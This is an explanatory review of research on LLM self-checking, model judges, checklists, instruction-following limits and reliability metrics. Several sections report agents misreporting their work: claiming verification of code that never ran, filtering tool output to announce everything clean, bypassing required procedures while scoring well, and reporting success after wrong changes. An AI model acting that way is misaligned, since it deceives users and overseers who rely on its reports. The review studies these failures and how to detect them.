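The small models did perform the checking step. In 83% of a sample of 41 self-checks, the model discussed the condition that made the solution wrong but still approved the solution. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

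Agrawal and colleagues also tested the larger checker without the form, letting it reason freely before choosing a solution. It was more accurate without the form on all three sets, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. With the form, it approved 87% of right solutions on the easiest set but only 25% on the hardest, so the software usually fell back on the majority answer. The researchers could not establish why. Each checker ran only once per problem, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the form made verdicts more repeatable. But the detailed checking procedure did lower accuracy with the same model, solutions and problems.

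### Why checks tend to confirm

Reasoning models often check their work without being told to. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of them on five sets of mathematics problems. The researchers used another model to mark each possible final answer in the reasoning, and treated everything after the first one as reflection. Over 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

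A check should confirm a right answer, so the small gain is better evidence that the checks were poor than the 90% figure, which doesn't show this on its own. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what useful checking requires.

Reflection seems to matter more in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions cut off after the first, second or later appearance of the answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on solutions with six appearances of the answer scored about four points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from better correction afterwards.

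Checks made during the reasoning may correct more errors than checks made at the end. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) separates checks of a single step from checks of the finished answer. Checks of single steps were about three times as common, and the corrections they produced were more likely to be right than the steps they replaced. Checks of the finished answer mostly restated it. This would explain how reasoning can improve accuracy while a final "check your answer" adds little. It also suggests that an instruction to check would work better during the reasoning than at the end, although none of these studies tested that directly.

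One reason checks confirm wrong answers is that the first answer influences the check. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had one model review another's answer and write the final one. They tested 48 pairs of models in both directions. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Qwen3 8B got this right on its own. Llama 3.1 8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. When Qwen reviewed Llama's answer, it worked out the correct limit but copied Llama's incomplete list and answered 10.

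When the first model got a question wrong that the reviewer could answer correctly alone, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model reviewing, and 17% with the weaker one. Review beat the stronger model working alone in only nine of 96 cases. A simple method that let both models answer independently and then chose between their answers was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than review, and cheaper. The mediating assessments protocol also keeps judgments independent, by having people write down their ratings before any discussion.

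Models may be especially bad at detecting their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models favoured their own answers to questions about medical images over other models' answers, and more strongly when their own were wrong.

A checking step that always confirms the model's first verdict changes neither accuracy nor consistency. A step that revises verdicts unreliably can make the model less consistent, because it may overturn a verdict the model first reached in every run, but only in some of those runs.

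### Reasoning before a verdict

A prompt can also require the steps before the model gives any judgment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this with four model judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. The researchers read the probability each judge gave to every possible score, not only the score it printed.

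Explaining before scoring made the judges' scores much more concentrated. On one benchmark, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for an answer fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. But when the researchers used the average of the score distribution as the final score, judges that skipped the explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons.

A narrower distribution can lose information because the judge's less likely scores may help show which answer is better. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, which reflect a slight preference for the first. If an explanation pushes the probability of a 7 close to 1 in both cases, the averages tie too and no longer show that preference.

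Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs in the same benchmark, and the average scores picked the better answer in 72% of those ties. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking the ties this way should add about 3.7 points, close to the four points the average gained over the most likely score. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* applies the same idea to repeated votes, where a narrow majority means something different from a unanimous vote.

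Explaining first did not always reduce accuracy. When the judges scored answers separately, skipping the explanation raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. When they had to choose the better of two answers, most did better with an explanation, and some of the small ones did much better. These models are old, and many current ones reason before every answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 100 papers and found that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with mathematics and logic, so it may be less useful for judging the quality of a text.

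The narrowing is also not the same as lower run-to-run noise. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation for each judgment and measured the spread of scores that could follow it. The full variance has two parts:

variance of scores = average variance after a given explanation + variance between explanations

Suppose a judge that gives no explanation scores an essay 6 or 8 with equal probability. If it has to write an explanation first, it might focus on the essay's faults in half of its runs and almost always give a 6, and focus on the strengths in the other half and almost always give an 8. The score is then nearly certain once the explanation is written, but two runs disagree as often as before.

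### Do prescribed styles of reasoning make answers repeatable?

In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested prescribed reasoning in language models on medical diagnosis. Each of five prompts told the model to reason in a different way: step by step, by listing possible diagnoses and narrowing them down, by matching symptoms with diseases, by working from the biology of the disease, or by updating probabilities as evidence came in. Three models answered each of 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease 100 times under each prompt, for a total of 912,000 answers.

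The prompt affected how repeatable ChatGPT-4's answers were, and they were most alike in meaning when it had to update probabilities. But under four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between cases the model diagnosed correctly and those it got wrong. Under the fifth, which was about matching symptoms, its word choices were more stable on the cases it got right.

This is weaker evidence than the number of answers suggests. The comparison with accuracy covered only ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, and the accuracy labels came from an earlier study's answers, not from the 100 new runs. Shyr and colleagues also measured the similarity of whole responses, so two responses that discussed the same symptoms could score as similar despite ending with different diagnoses. All three models are old, and one, Llama 3.2 1B, was very small even when it was released. Every prompt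 prescribed some kind of reasoning, so the study can't isolate the effect of prescribing it. In the depression ratings, by contrast, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy, but that correlation was across raters, whereas this study compared cases within one model.

### Can longer reasoning add noise?

Extra steps don't always make a model's answers more consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini and split the error into bias and variance. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer.

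Harder questions take longer, which could explain this. So the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them into runs with longer reasoning than usual and runs with shorter reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but variance again made up more of the error in the longer runs. The same was true of coding agents that took more actions.

This still doesn't show that extra reasoning caused the noise, because a model may reason for longer in runs that have already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved and the share of error from variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Requiring more steps is more like raising the budget than like selecting the runs that happened to be long. On some tests, the examples in the prompt also changed between runs, so not all of the variation was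 run-to-run noise. The results suggest that more steps don't always make a model more consistent, but not that they usually make it less consistent.

Averaging was more dependable. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same.

### Checks that bring in new evidence

Running a program, doing a sum with a calculator or looking up a guideline can reveal something that rereading cannot. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied this in ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In their example, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. The script looks fine, but when the agent tries it on a realistic address, the database returns an error because the script treats part of the address as the database's name.

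The researchers found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point, and used the official test to see whether the solution was right. They could then follow each part of the check:

| Part of the check | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| The agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| The check finds an error when the solution is wrong | 61.4% |
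| The check passes the solution when it is right | 90.3% |
| The agent repairs an error that it has found | 49.4% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first solution and the last, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. This is a far larger gain than reflection produced in Kang and colleagues' study, but the tasks differ and these agents had many more errors to repair. Some of the gain may also come from further work unrelated to checking, since no comparison group of agents stopped at the first solution.

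An instruction to check would have added almost nothing here, because the agents already checked nearly every time, which the software they ran in may have encouraged. They often failed to detect or repair errors. Their tests caught 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those, so they fixed only about 30% of wrong solutions overall. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. An agent that misunderstands a task can write a test that contains the same misunderstanding, and its wrong solution will pass.

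Models needed training to check their work better. Luo and colleagues had smaller models write a first solution, had a stronger model take over to test and repair it, and then trained the smaller models on the stronger model's tests and repairs. The smaller models' pass rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, which was 4.5 to 8.6 points more than the gain from training on the stronger model's complete solutions.

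Consulting a guideline gives a model another kind of evidence. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of models that recommend cancer treatment. In one study, a chatbot built on Claude 2 was 89% accurate when given the treatment guidelines, compared with 86% for Claude 2 alone. These models are several generations old, and a current one may recall or apply the guidelines more accurately. In another study, disagreements between the model and the doctors often arose because the prompt left out facts such as how frail the patient was. The model might get those facts by asking the doctor, but not by checking the guideline again.

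## Do checklists prevent rare omissions?

A grader who can count words, and nearly always does, will still occasionally forget. A reminder at the right moment is enough to prevent this. Errors of judgment are harder to fix, because a grader who can't tell real references from invented ones does no better after reading "check the references" on a checklist.

Let o be the chance that a judge skips a step, and s the chance of doing it correctly once the judge starts it. Then

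chance of a correct step = (1 − o) × s

A checklist mainly lowers o, the chance of skipping a step. If o is 0.05 and s, the chance of doing the step correctly when it isn't skipped, is 0.99, a reminder that prevents every omission raises the chance of a correct step from 0.94 to 0.99. If s is only 0.6, the same reminder raises it from 0.57 to 0.60.

Researchers can estimate s for a model by giving it each requirement on its own. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) did this with GPT-4o, now an old model. GPT-4o added a title and avoided commas every time, but it met a requirement about how many times a specific character appeared only 62% of the time. If the same model leaves out the title when a prompt contains a dozen requirements, a reminder may fix that omission, but it won't make the model better at counting characters.

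### Missed steps in simulated emergencies

The clearest evidence from people comes from a trial that counted missed steps. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues had operating-room teams from three institutions manage simulated crises such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had written checklists in a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the other half. The trial included 17 teams and 106 scenarios, according to Becker's ASC's *Study: surgical checklists improve safety in OR crises*. Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% with the checklists.

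Every team worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the gap. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes two similar simulations. In the surgical ward simulation, a written aid cut omissions of critical steps from 33% to 10%. In the intensive care simulation, checklists raised the number of key items teams carried out from seven to nine.

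The simulations were good conditions for a checklist because the researchers gave the teams the lists. In a real emergency, somebody has to recognise the crisis and fetch the right page. The simulations also can't show how many patients the extra steps would have saved.

### Surgical checklists in real hospitals

Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist for routine operations. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, according to *Surgical checklists*. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison in Ontario and found no significant change in outcomes. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports an 8.5% fall in deaths at that hospital.

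One explanation is that a hospital can adopt a checklist while its teams rush through it or tick the boxes afterwards. *Surgical checklists* notes that implementation has sometimes fallen short. The cardiac study reports 62% lower mortality with its own checklist, but that figure may overstate the checklist's effect, because teams have less time for a checklist in desperate emergencies, when patients are also more likely to die. Another study, of 426 hospitals in 28 European countries, found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and deaths within individual countries.

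Another explanation is that some hospitals had fewer omissions to prevent. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports that after hospitals introduced checklists, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% in the Philippines, mostly in wound infections, and from 12.4% to 8.0% in England. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* also cites evidence that the effect may be larger in emergency settings in poorer countries.

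Even a list that works well may have little effect on deaths. As an invented example, suppose a list cuts the skipping of one step from 5% of operations to 1%, and skipping that step kills one patient in 50. Deaths then fall by 0.04 × 0.02, or eight in 10,000 operations. If 1% of patients died without the list, that is a relative fall of 8%, or 4% if teams use the list in only half of their operations. A result like Ontario's is therefore compatible with a list that prevents most omissions of a step, but hard to reconcile with a true reduction in deaths anywhere near 47%.

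Before-and-after studies may also mistake the effects of other improvements for effects of the checklist. Scotland offers a better comparison. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the death rate among surgical patients there had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year, then fell by 0.069 a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement. The checklist was part of a wider safety programme, though, so other parts of the programme may have contributed. The WHO list also doesn't seem to reduce blood clots in deep veins, which it does not target, and this supports the view that its effect is specific.

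### More instructions, more omissions

Models leave things out even though they don't get tired. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) told 20 models to write business reports that included a list of exact words. The lists had between 10 and 500 words, and each model wrote five reports for each list length. Software counted a word as modified if the report contained only a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability", and as omitted if the report contained neither the word nor a variant.

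When asked to include every word on a list, the strongest reasoning models included nearly all of them on lists of up to about 150 words. At 500 words, the best model included 68%. Most errors on long lists were omissions, and Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for each one it altered. Models were more likely to omit words from the last third of a list than from the first third, especially on lists of 150 to 200 words. On longer lists, the omissions were spread more evenly. Any of these models can write the word "accountability" when asked, so these failures are almost purely omissions.

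Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test and found that newer models included all 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words when the list reached about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, despite a dip at 4,000. Models also failed in other ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the report was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

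A model that scores 99% on 5,000 words still omits about 50 of them in each report. If a model follows each of n instructions with probability r, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability rⁿ. At r = 0.999, it follows every instruction in a list of 2,000 only 14% of the time. This matters for a safety checklist, where a single missing item may be critical.

Including a word is also about the easiest instruction to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for real agents, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, some of them conditional. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), which includes a survey of this research, reports that the best model *AGENTIF* tested followed fewer than 30% of these instructions perfectly. Newer models would probably do better. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 experiment by Eliav in which five models received between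 10 and 160 rules. At 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. This could happen even if a model followed each rule 95% of the time, since 0.95⁸⁰ is about 0.02.

In another 2026 experiment, by Mittal and described by Kutomanov, models had to meet formatting requirements while working on a second task. Compliance fell most for requirements that applied at the end of the answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

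### When is another item worth adding?

So far this assumes that adding an item leaves the others alone. If a longer list makes a model more likely to drop each item, a new item can cause more omissions than it prevents. Suppose a list has n items and the model omits each with probability q. Adding one more raises that probability to q′. Without an entry on the list, the model would omit the new step with probability b. The new item reduces the expected number of omissions if

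b − q′ > n × (q′ − q)

On a list of 40 items with q = 0.5%, q′ = 0.6% and b = 5%, the new entry prevents 0.044 omissions per case and causes 0.040, a net reduction of only 0.004. On a list of 60 items with the same probabilities, it would prevent 0.044 and cause 0.060. Omissions should also be weighted by the harm they do. An item about font size could be a bad addition even to a short list if it occasionally causes an item about drug allergies to be missed.

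For a strong model and a short list of simple items, crowding seems to do almost no harm, since the best models in the keyword tests made almost no errors until the lists were long. Crowding is more of a concern with weaker models or complicated items. Someone who maintains a checklist can test for it by adding an item and counting omissions among the old ones. Testing only the new item would not reveal those omissions.

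### Noticing what is missing

A second reader could catch an omission afterwards, but models find this hard. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and the models had to list what had been removed. Ordinary file-comparison software would find every missing line, but the models' best average F1 score was 71%, and none scored above 40% on computer code.

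Models detected additions much more reliably than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the detection of omissions by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting omissions to the models' attention mechanism, which looks up pieces of text and has none to look up in a gap.

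These models are old, but newer ones have a similar weakness with pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each of 452 images and asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "no" in 40% to 70% of cases (43% for GPT-6 Luna and 54% for Claude Sonnet 5.5), compared with 97.6% for people.

The weakness affects model judges too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations. Some notes lacked a fact that the transcript established, and others contained an added or altered one. The researchers compared the judge's scores for each flawed note and for the same note without the flaw. Counting ties as half, eight versions of the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact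 was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Asking about omissions directly made little difference. The yes-or-no judges that had to check for completeness flagged about 41% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Voting and rewording didn't produce a usable judge either.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by having a model list the facts in the transcript first, then check whether each one appeared in the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that asked for the same procedure caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. The list gives the judge specific facts to look for, as splitting a reference answer into claims did in Zhang's experiment. Both methods still missed most omissions, and they usually failed when a fact missing from one part of the note was mentioned in another.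 The main experiments didn't let the judges reason before answering, so stronger settings might do better.

This suggests replacing the rubric question "is anything important missing?" with named items, such as "does the note record the patient's allergies?" A judge can write the list itself, but one judge in the study that did so, with about 25 items for each consultation, still got only 65% of the omission pairs right, perhaps because its checklist left out some of the same facts.

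### Written procedures for agents

Agents that carry out long tasks often work from written procedures. One form is a Skill, a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent can open when a task needs it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without Skills. *Learning by Doing* (2026) and *ORAgentBench* (2026) made similar comparisons, the first on simulated business tasks and the second on problems such as scheduling.

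Software projects often contain a file called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how the project works and which tools to use. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents programming tasks with and without such files. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave all their agents the same business procedure, but some received it whole and others got one step at a time, with software holding back the next step until the agent reported on the current one.

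| Study | Change in success | Did it count skipped steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 33.9% → 50.5% | No |
| *Learning by Doing* | 73 to 94 tasks won and 14 to 32 lost, for each model setting | No, but it recorded how failed runs ended |
| *ORAgentBench* | 8 tasks won and 12 lost, out of 107 | No, but it counted commands and attempts |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | No significant change | Partly, by counting uses of the recommended tools |
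| Schabert and Peters | Down 2.5 to 4.7 points for three models, no significant change for the fourth | Yes |

The large gain from Skills can't be attributed to procedure alone, because Skills also contain information. The most useful ones included working scripts, good data sources and details of the file format that the tests required. When three of the agents had to write their own Skills before starting, their pass rates fell 8 to 12 points below those of agents with no Skills. This was partly because the agents sometimes never found what they had written, or had less effort left for the task after writing it.

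Longer guidance also helped less. Tasks with one to three Skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The most comprehensive Skills added only 0.7 points. This fits the worry about crowding, but the tasks also differed, and harder ones may have come with more documentation. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the worst cases, the Skill prescribed a needlessly heavy method or replaced a better one the agent would have chosen itself. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) similarly found that Skills can fail when agents follow them too rigidly.

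The AGENTS.md results show that agents can follow instructions without succeeding much more often. Agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. Yet developer-written files raised the success rate by only 2.4 points, which could be chance, and model-written files lowered it slightly while raising average costs by about 20%. The files may still have been useful to the developers, since tests seldom check whether an agent followed the project's conventions.

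### Skipped steps behind correct answers

An agent can reach the correct result even when it skips a required step. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, received a perfect score. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one required procedure, for instance by doing arithmetic without the calculator the rules told it to use.

Schabert and Peters found the same problem in checks on business customers. When agents received the whole procedure at once, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed it, perhaps because most customers were easy to classify. A verification step only matters when its result would change the answer, so an agent can skip it for a long time without any effect on its score and then miss the rare case the step was meant to catch.

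Delivering one step at a time had these effects across 12 kinds of business task:

| Model | Runs with at least half of the expected steps | Runs on the most common path | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | −3.8 points |

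This is close to the pattern in the report's title. The agents followed the procedure more often and more uniformly, but three of the four became slightly less accurate. This was partly because some shortcuts had been giving correct answers, and partly because an agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead, which hurt most in procedures with many branches. Each agent did each task only once, so the middle column compares runs on different tasks and doesn't measure how much results vary when an agent repeats the same task.

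The gain in completed steps depends on how completion is defined. If a run counts only when it includes every expected step, the gain becomes a loss for the two strongest models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Schabert and Peters argue that the benchmark can't resolve this because it doesn't record which steps each task actually needs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforcing steps stops agents from bypassing a procedure entirely, but weak evidence that it prevents occasional omissions.

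Enforcement also makes agents carry out bad steps. Schabert and Peters excluded one set of tasks because a faulty barcode tool made the correct procedure give the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Agents that avoided the tool did better.

### Checks reported but not done

If an agent only has to say that it ran a required check, it may say so without running it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

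Invented checks seem to be a small part of this. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 4% misdescribed what the agent had done or when, and 6% misreported the result of a check, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. These proportions probably understate invented checks, since users are more likely to challenge a claim when something visibly breaks.

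*AgentSWE* (2026), which tested agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. In four, the agent said that the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

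A reminder does not clearly prevent rare omissions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents a reminder and counted their unsupported claims to have verified their work. In the first phase of the task, these claims fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs. Over the whole task, they rose from 22 to 32, though that rise could be due to chance.

The alternative is to require evidence that somebody else can inspect, such as a test log. Under the useful standard in *Knowing When to Stop*, a claim of verification counts only if a relevant check ran after the last change, on the version that the agent delivered. Applying this standard requires a log with the command, its full output and the version of the code. The software that ran the command should produce the log, because an agent that writes its own log can make the same mistakes there as in its report. In one session that Yang and colleagues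 studied, an agent filtered a tool's output to the lines containing "Checked" and then announced that everything was clean. Those lines showed that a check had run, but not that it had found no errors.

Logs also make automatic review possible. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and checks each against the agent's records, guided by their list of typical problems. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model had the same records but was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. As with the medical notes, giving the model specific things to check worked better than asking an open question.

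A log still can't show that the agent ran the right check. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) separates recording what ran from interpreting how much it proves, and reports responses that reached the correct verdict while misstating the facts behind it. In one *ORAgentBench* task, an agent left a business rule out of its solution and then wrote a validator that omitted the same rule. The log would have shown a real test that passed. Someone who wrote the test from the original requirements, without seeing the agent's solution, would have been more likely to include the rule.

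## How should rare failures be measured when the mean pass rate hides them?

The top five of 18 models have mean pass rates of 96% to 98% on Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of elementary tasks. The same five average 85.8% when all 16 attempts across four related prompts must succeed.

The benchmark has 136 families of four prompts. Each family starts from one question, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and adds three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Every model answered each prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used those answers to estimate each prompt's pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, and multiplied the four estimates to get a score for the family. The table shows the top five models and, for comparison, the twelfth.

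| Model | Mean pass rate | All 4 attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

If every attempt had the same 97.8% chance of success, independently of the others, all 16 would succeed 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on all 16 much more often because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts with mixed results.

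Testing variants also found failures that the original questions would have missed. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant and 11 wrong answers on the other three prompts combined.

### What the selection of prompts does to the figures

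These percentages don't measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They filtered the variants similarly with seven models. Suppose one easy question in 50 is troublesome, and models fail the troublesome ones a quarter of the time and never fail the rest. Their failure rate on all easy questions would be 0.5%, but a test built from questions that had already caused a failure would give a rate of 25%.

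Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, which reduces one distortion. A model used to select a prompt may have failed it by chance, in which case its later results would look better than the selection implied. The newer models weren't used in the original filtering, although answers from tested models did influence the later quality check and the choice of which variant to drop from each family. But the newer models seem to share many of the older models' weaknesses, so the prompts are still unusually hard for them. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models, or for showing how quickly small error rates add up, than for estimating how often a model will fail in use.

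Individual human raters working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' means. Nobody tested whether a person would get all 16 attempts right.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score rose from 35.3% at low reasoning effort to 67.6% at maximum effort. Its mean pass rate also rose, from 79.3% to 91.7%, so the model became more accurate as well as more dependable. Kelly and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly improves reliability rather than capability, since at least one attempt at each family nearly always succeeded at either setting. But that measure of capability was already 99.3% and had almost no room to rise.

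### Similar means, different failures

Thinkingbox, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, has 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Software checks whether the agent left the company's records in the right state. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Leaving aside the models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, the six with the highest means had these results:

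| Model | Mean pass rate | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is fifth by mean pass rate and second by pass^20. Its mean is within a point of Kimi-K3's, but it had more than three times as many tasks that it always passed and nearly five times as many that it always failed. A company that could identify in advance which tasks GPT-6 Astra handles and send the rest to a person would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra. If an automatic check could pick out the successful attempt, Kimi-K3 would be more useful, because it solved all but 31 tasks at least once.

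Some of the variation comes from the model that plays the customer. Its wording differs from run to run, and it sometimes makes things up. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of a sample of its follow-up messages as unsupported, with rates from 0.4% to 23.9% depending on which agent it was talking to. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked, so the true rate is probably lower, but unsupported messages from the customer model may have caused some of the agents' failures.

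### What pass^k leaves out

Two agents can have the same pass^20 and very different failure rates. An agent that always fails a tenth of its tasks and never fails the others has a pass^20 of 0.90. So does an agent that fails 0.53% of its attempts at each task (0.9947²⁰ ≈ 0.90). The first agent fails about 19 times as often overall, but its failures are easier to find and avoid because the second agent could fail on any task.

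Pass^k also counts every failure as equally bad. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck gets the same zero as one that refunds the wrong customer and reports success. In an analysis of about 80,000 failed runs on Thinkingbox, 43% had left an extra, unintended change in the records. In 67%, the agent had changed something, finished normally and received no error from its last tool call.

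Failures can also cluster in one kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on analysing industrial data in stages, where each stage is valid only if an earlier check passes. For instance, an agent shouldn't analyse a gauge's measurements if the gauge is too imprecise. The benchmark paired decisions at the same point in the workflow and changed only the data, so that the agent should continue in one version and stop or take a different route in the other. Agents were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have. If only one decision in 20 called for stopping or taking a different route, overall accuracy would still be 88%.

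In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the failed check and then ran the analysis that the check ruled out. The scoring is strict, because running such an analysis counts as an error even if the agent disregards the result in its final report. But experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped.

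Telling agents that they were allowed to stop is a very light procedural scaffold, and its effect on the top-ranked agent shows why the types of error need separate counts:

| Top-ranked agent | Without permission to stop | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Right when it should not continue (52 decisions) | 23% | 79% |
| Right when it should continue (248 decisions) | 82% | 67% |
| Right overall | 72% | 69% |

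Overall accuracy fell, so a team that tracked only the mean would have rejected the instruction. But the instruction prevented about 29 unjustified analyses and added about 37 errors on decisions where the agent should have continued. It is worth using if an unjustified analysis does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a needless stop. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided this tradeoff, because its accuracy rose from 17% to 44% on the decisions where it should not continue and stayed at 81% on the others.

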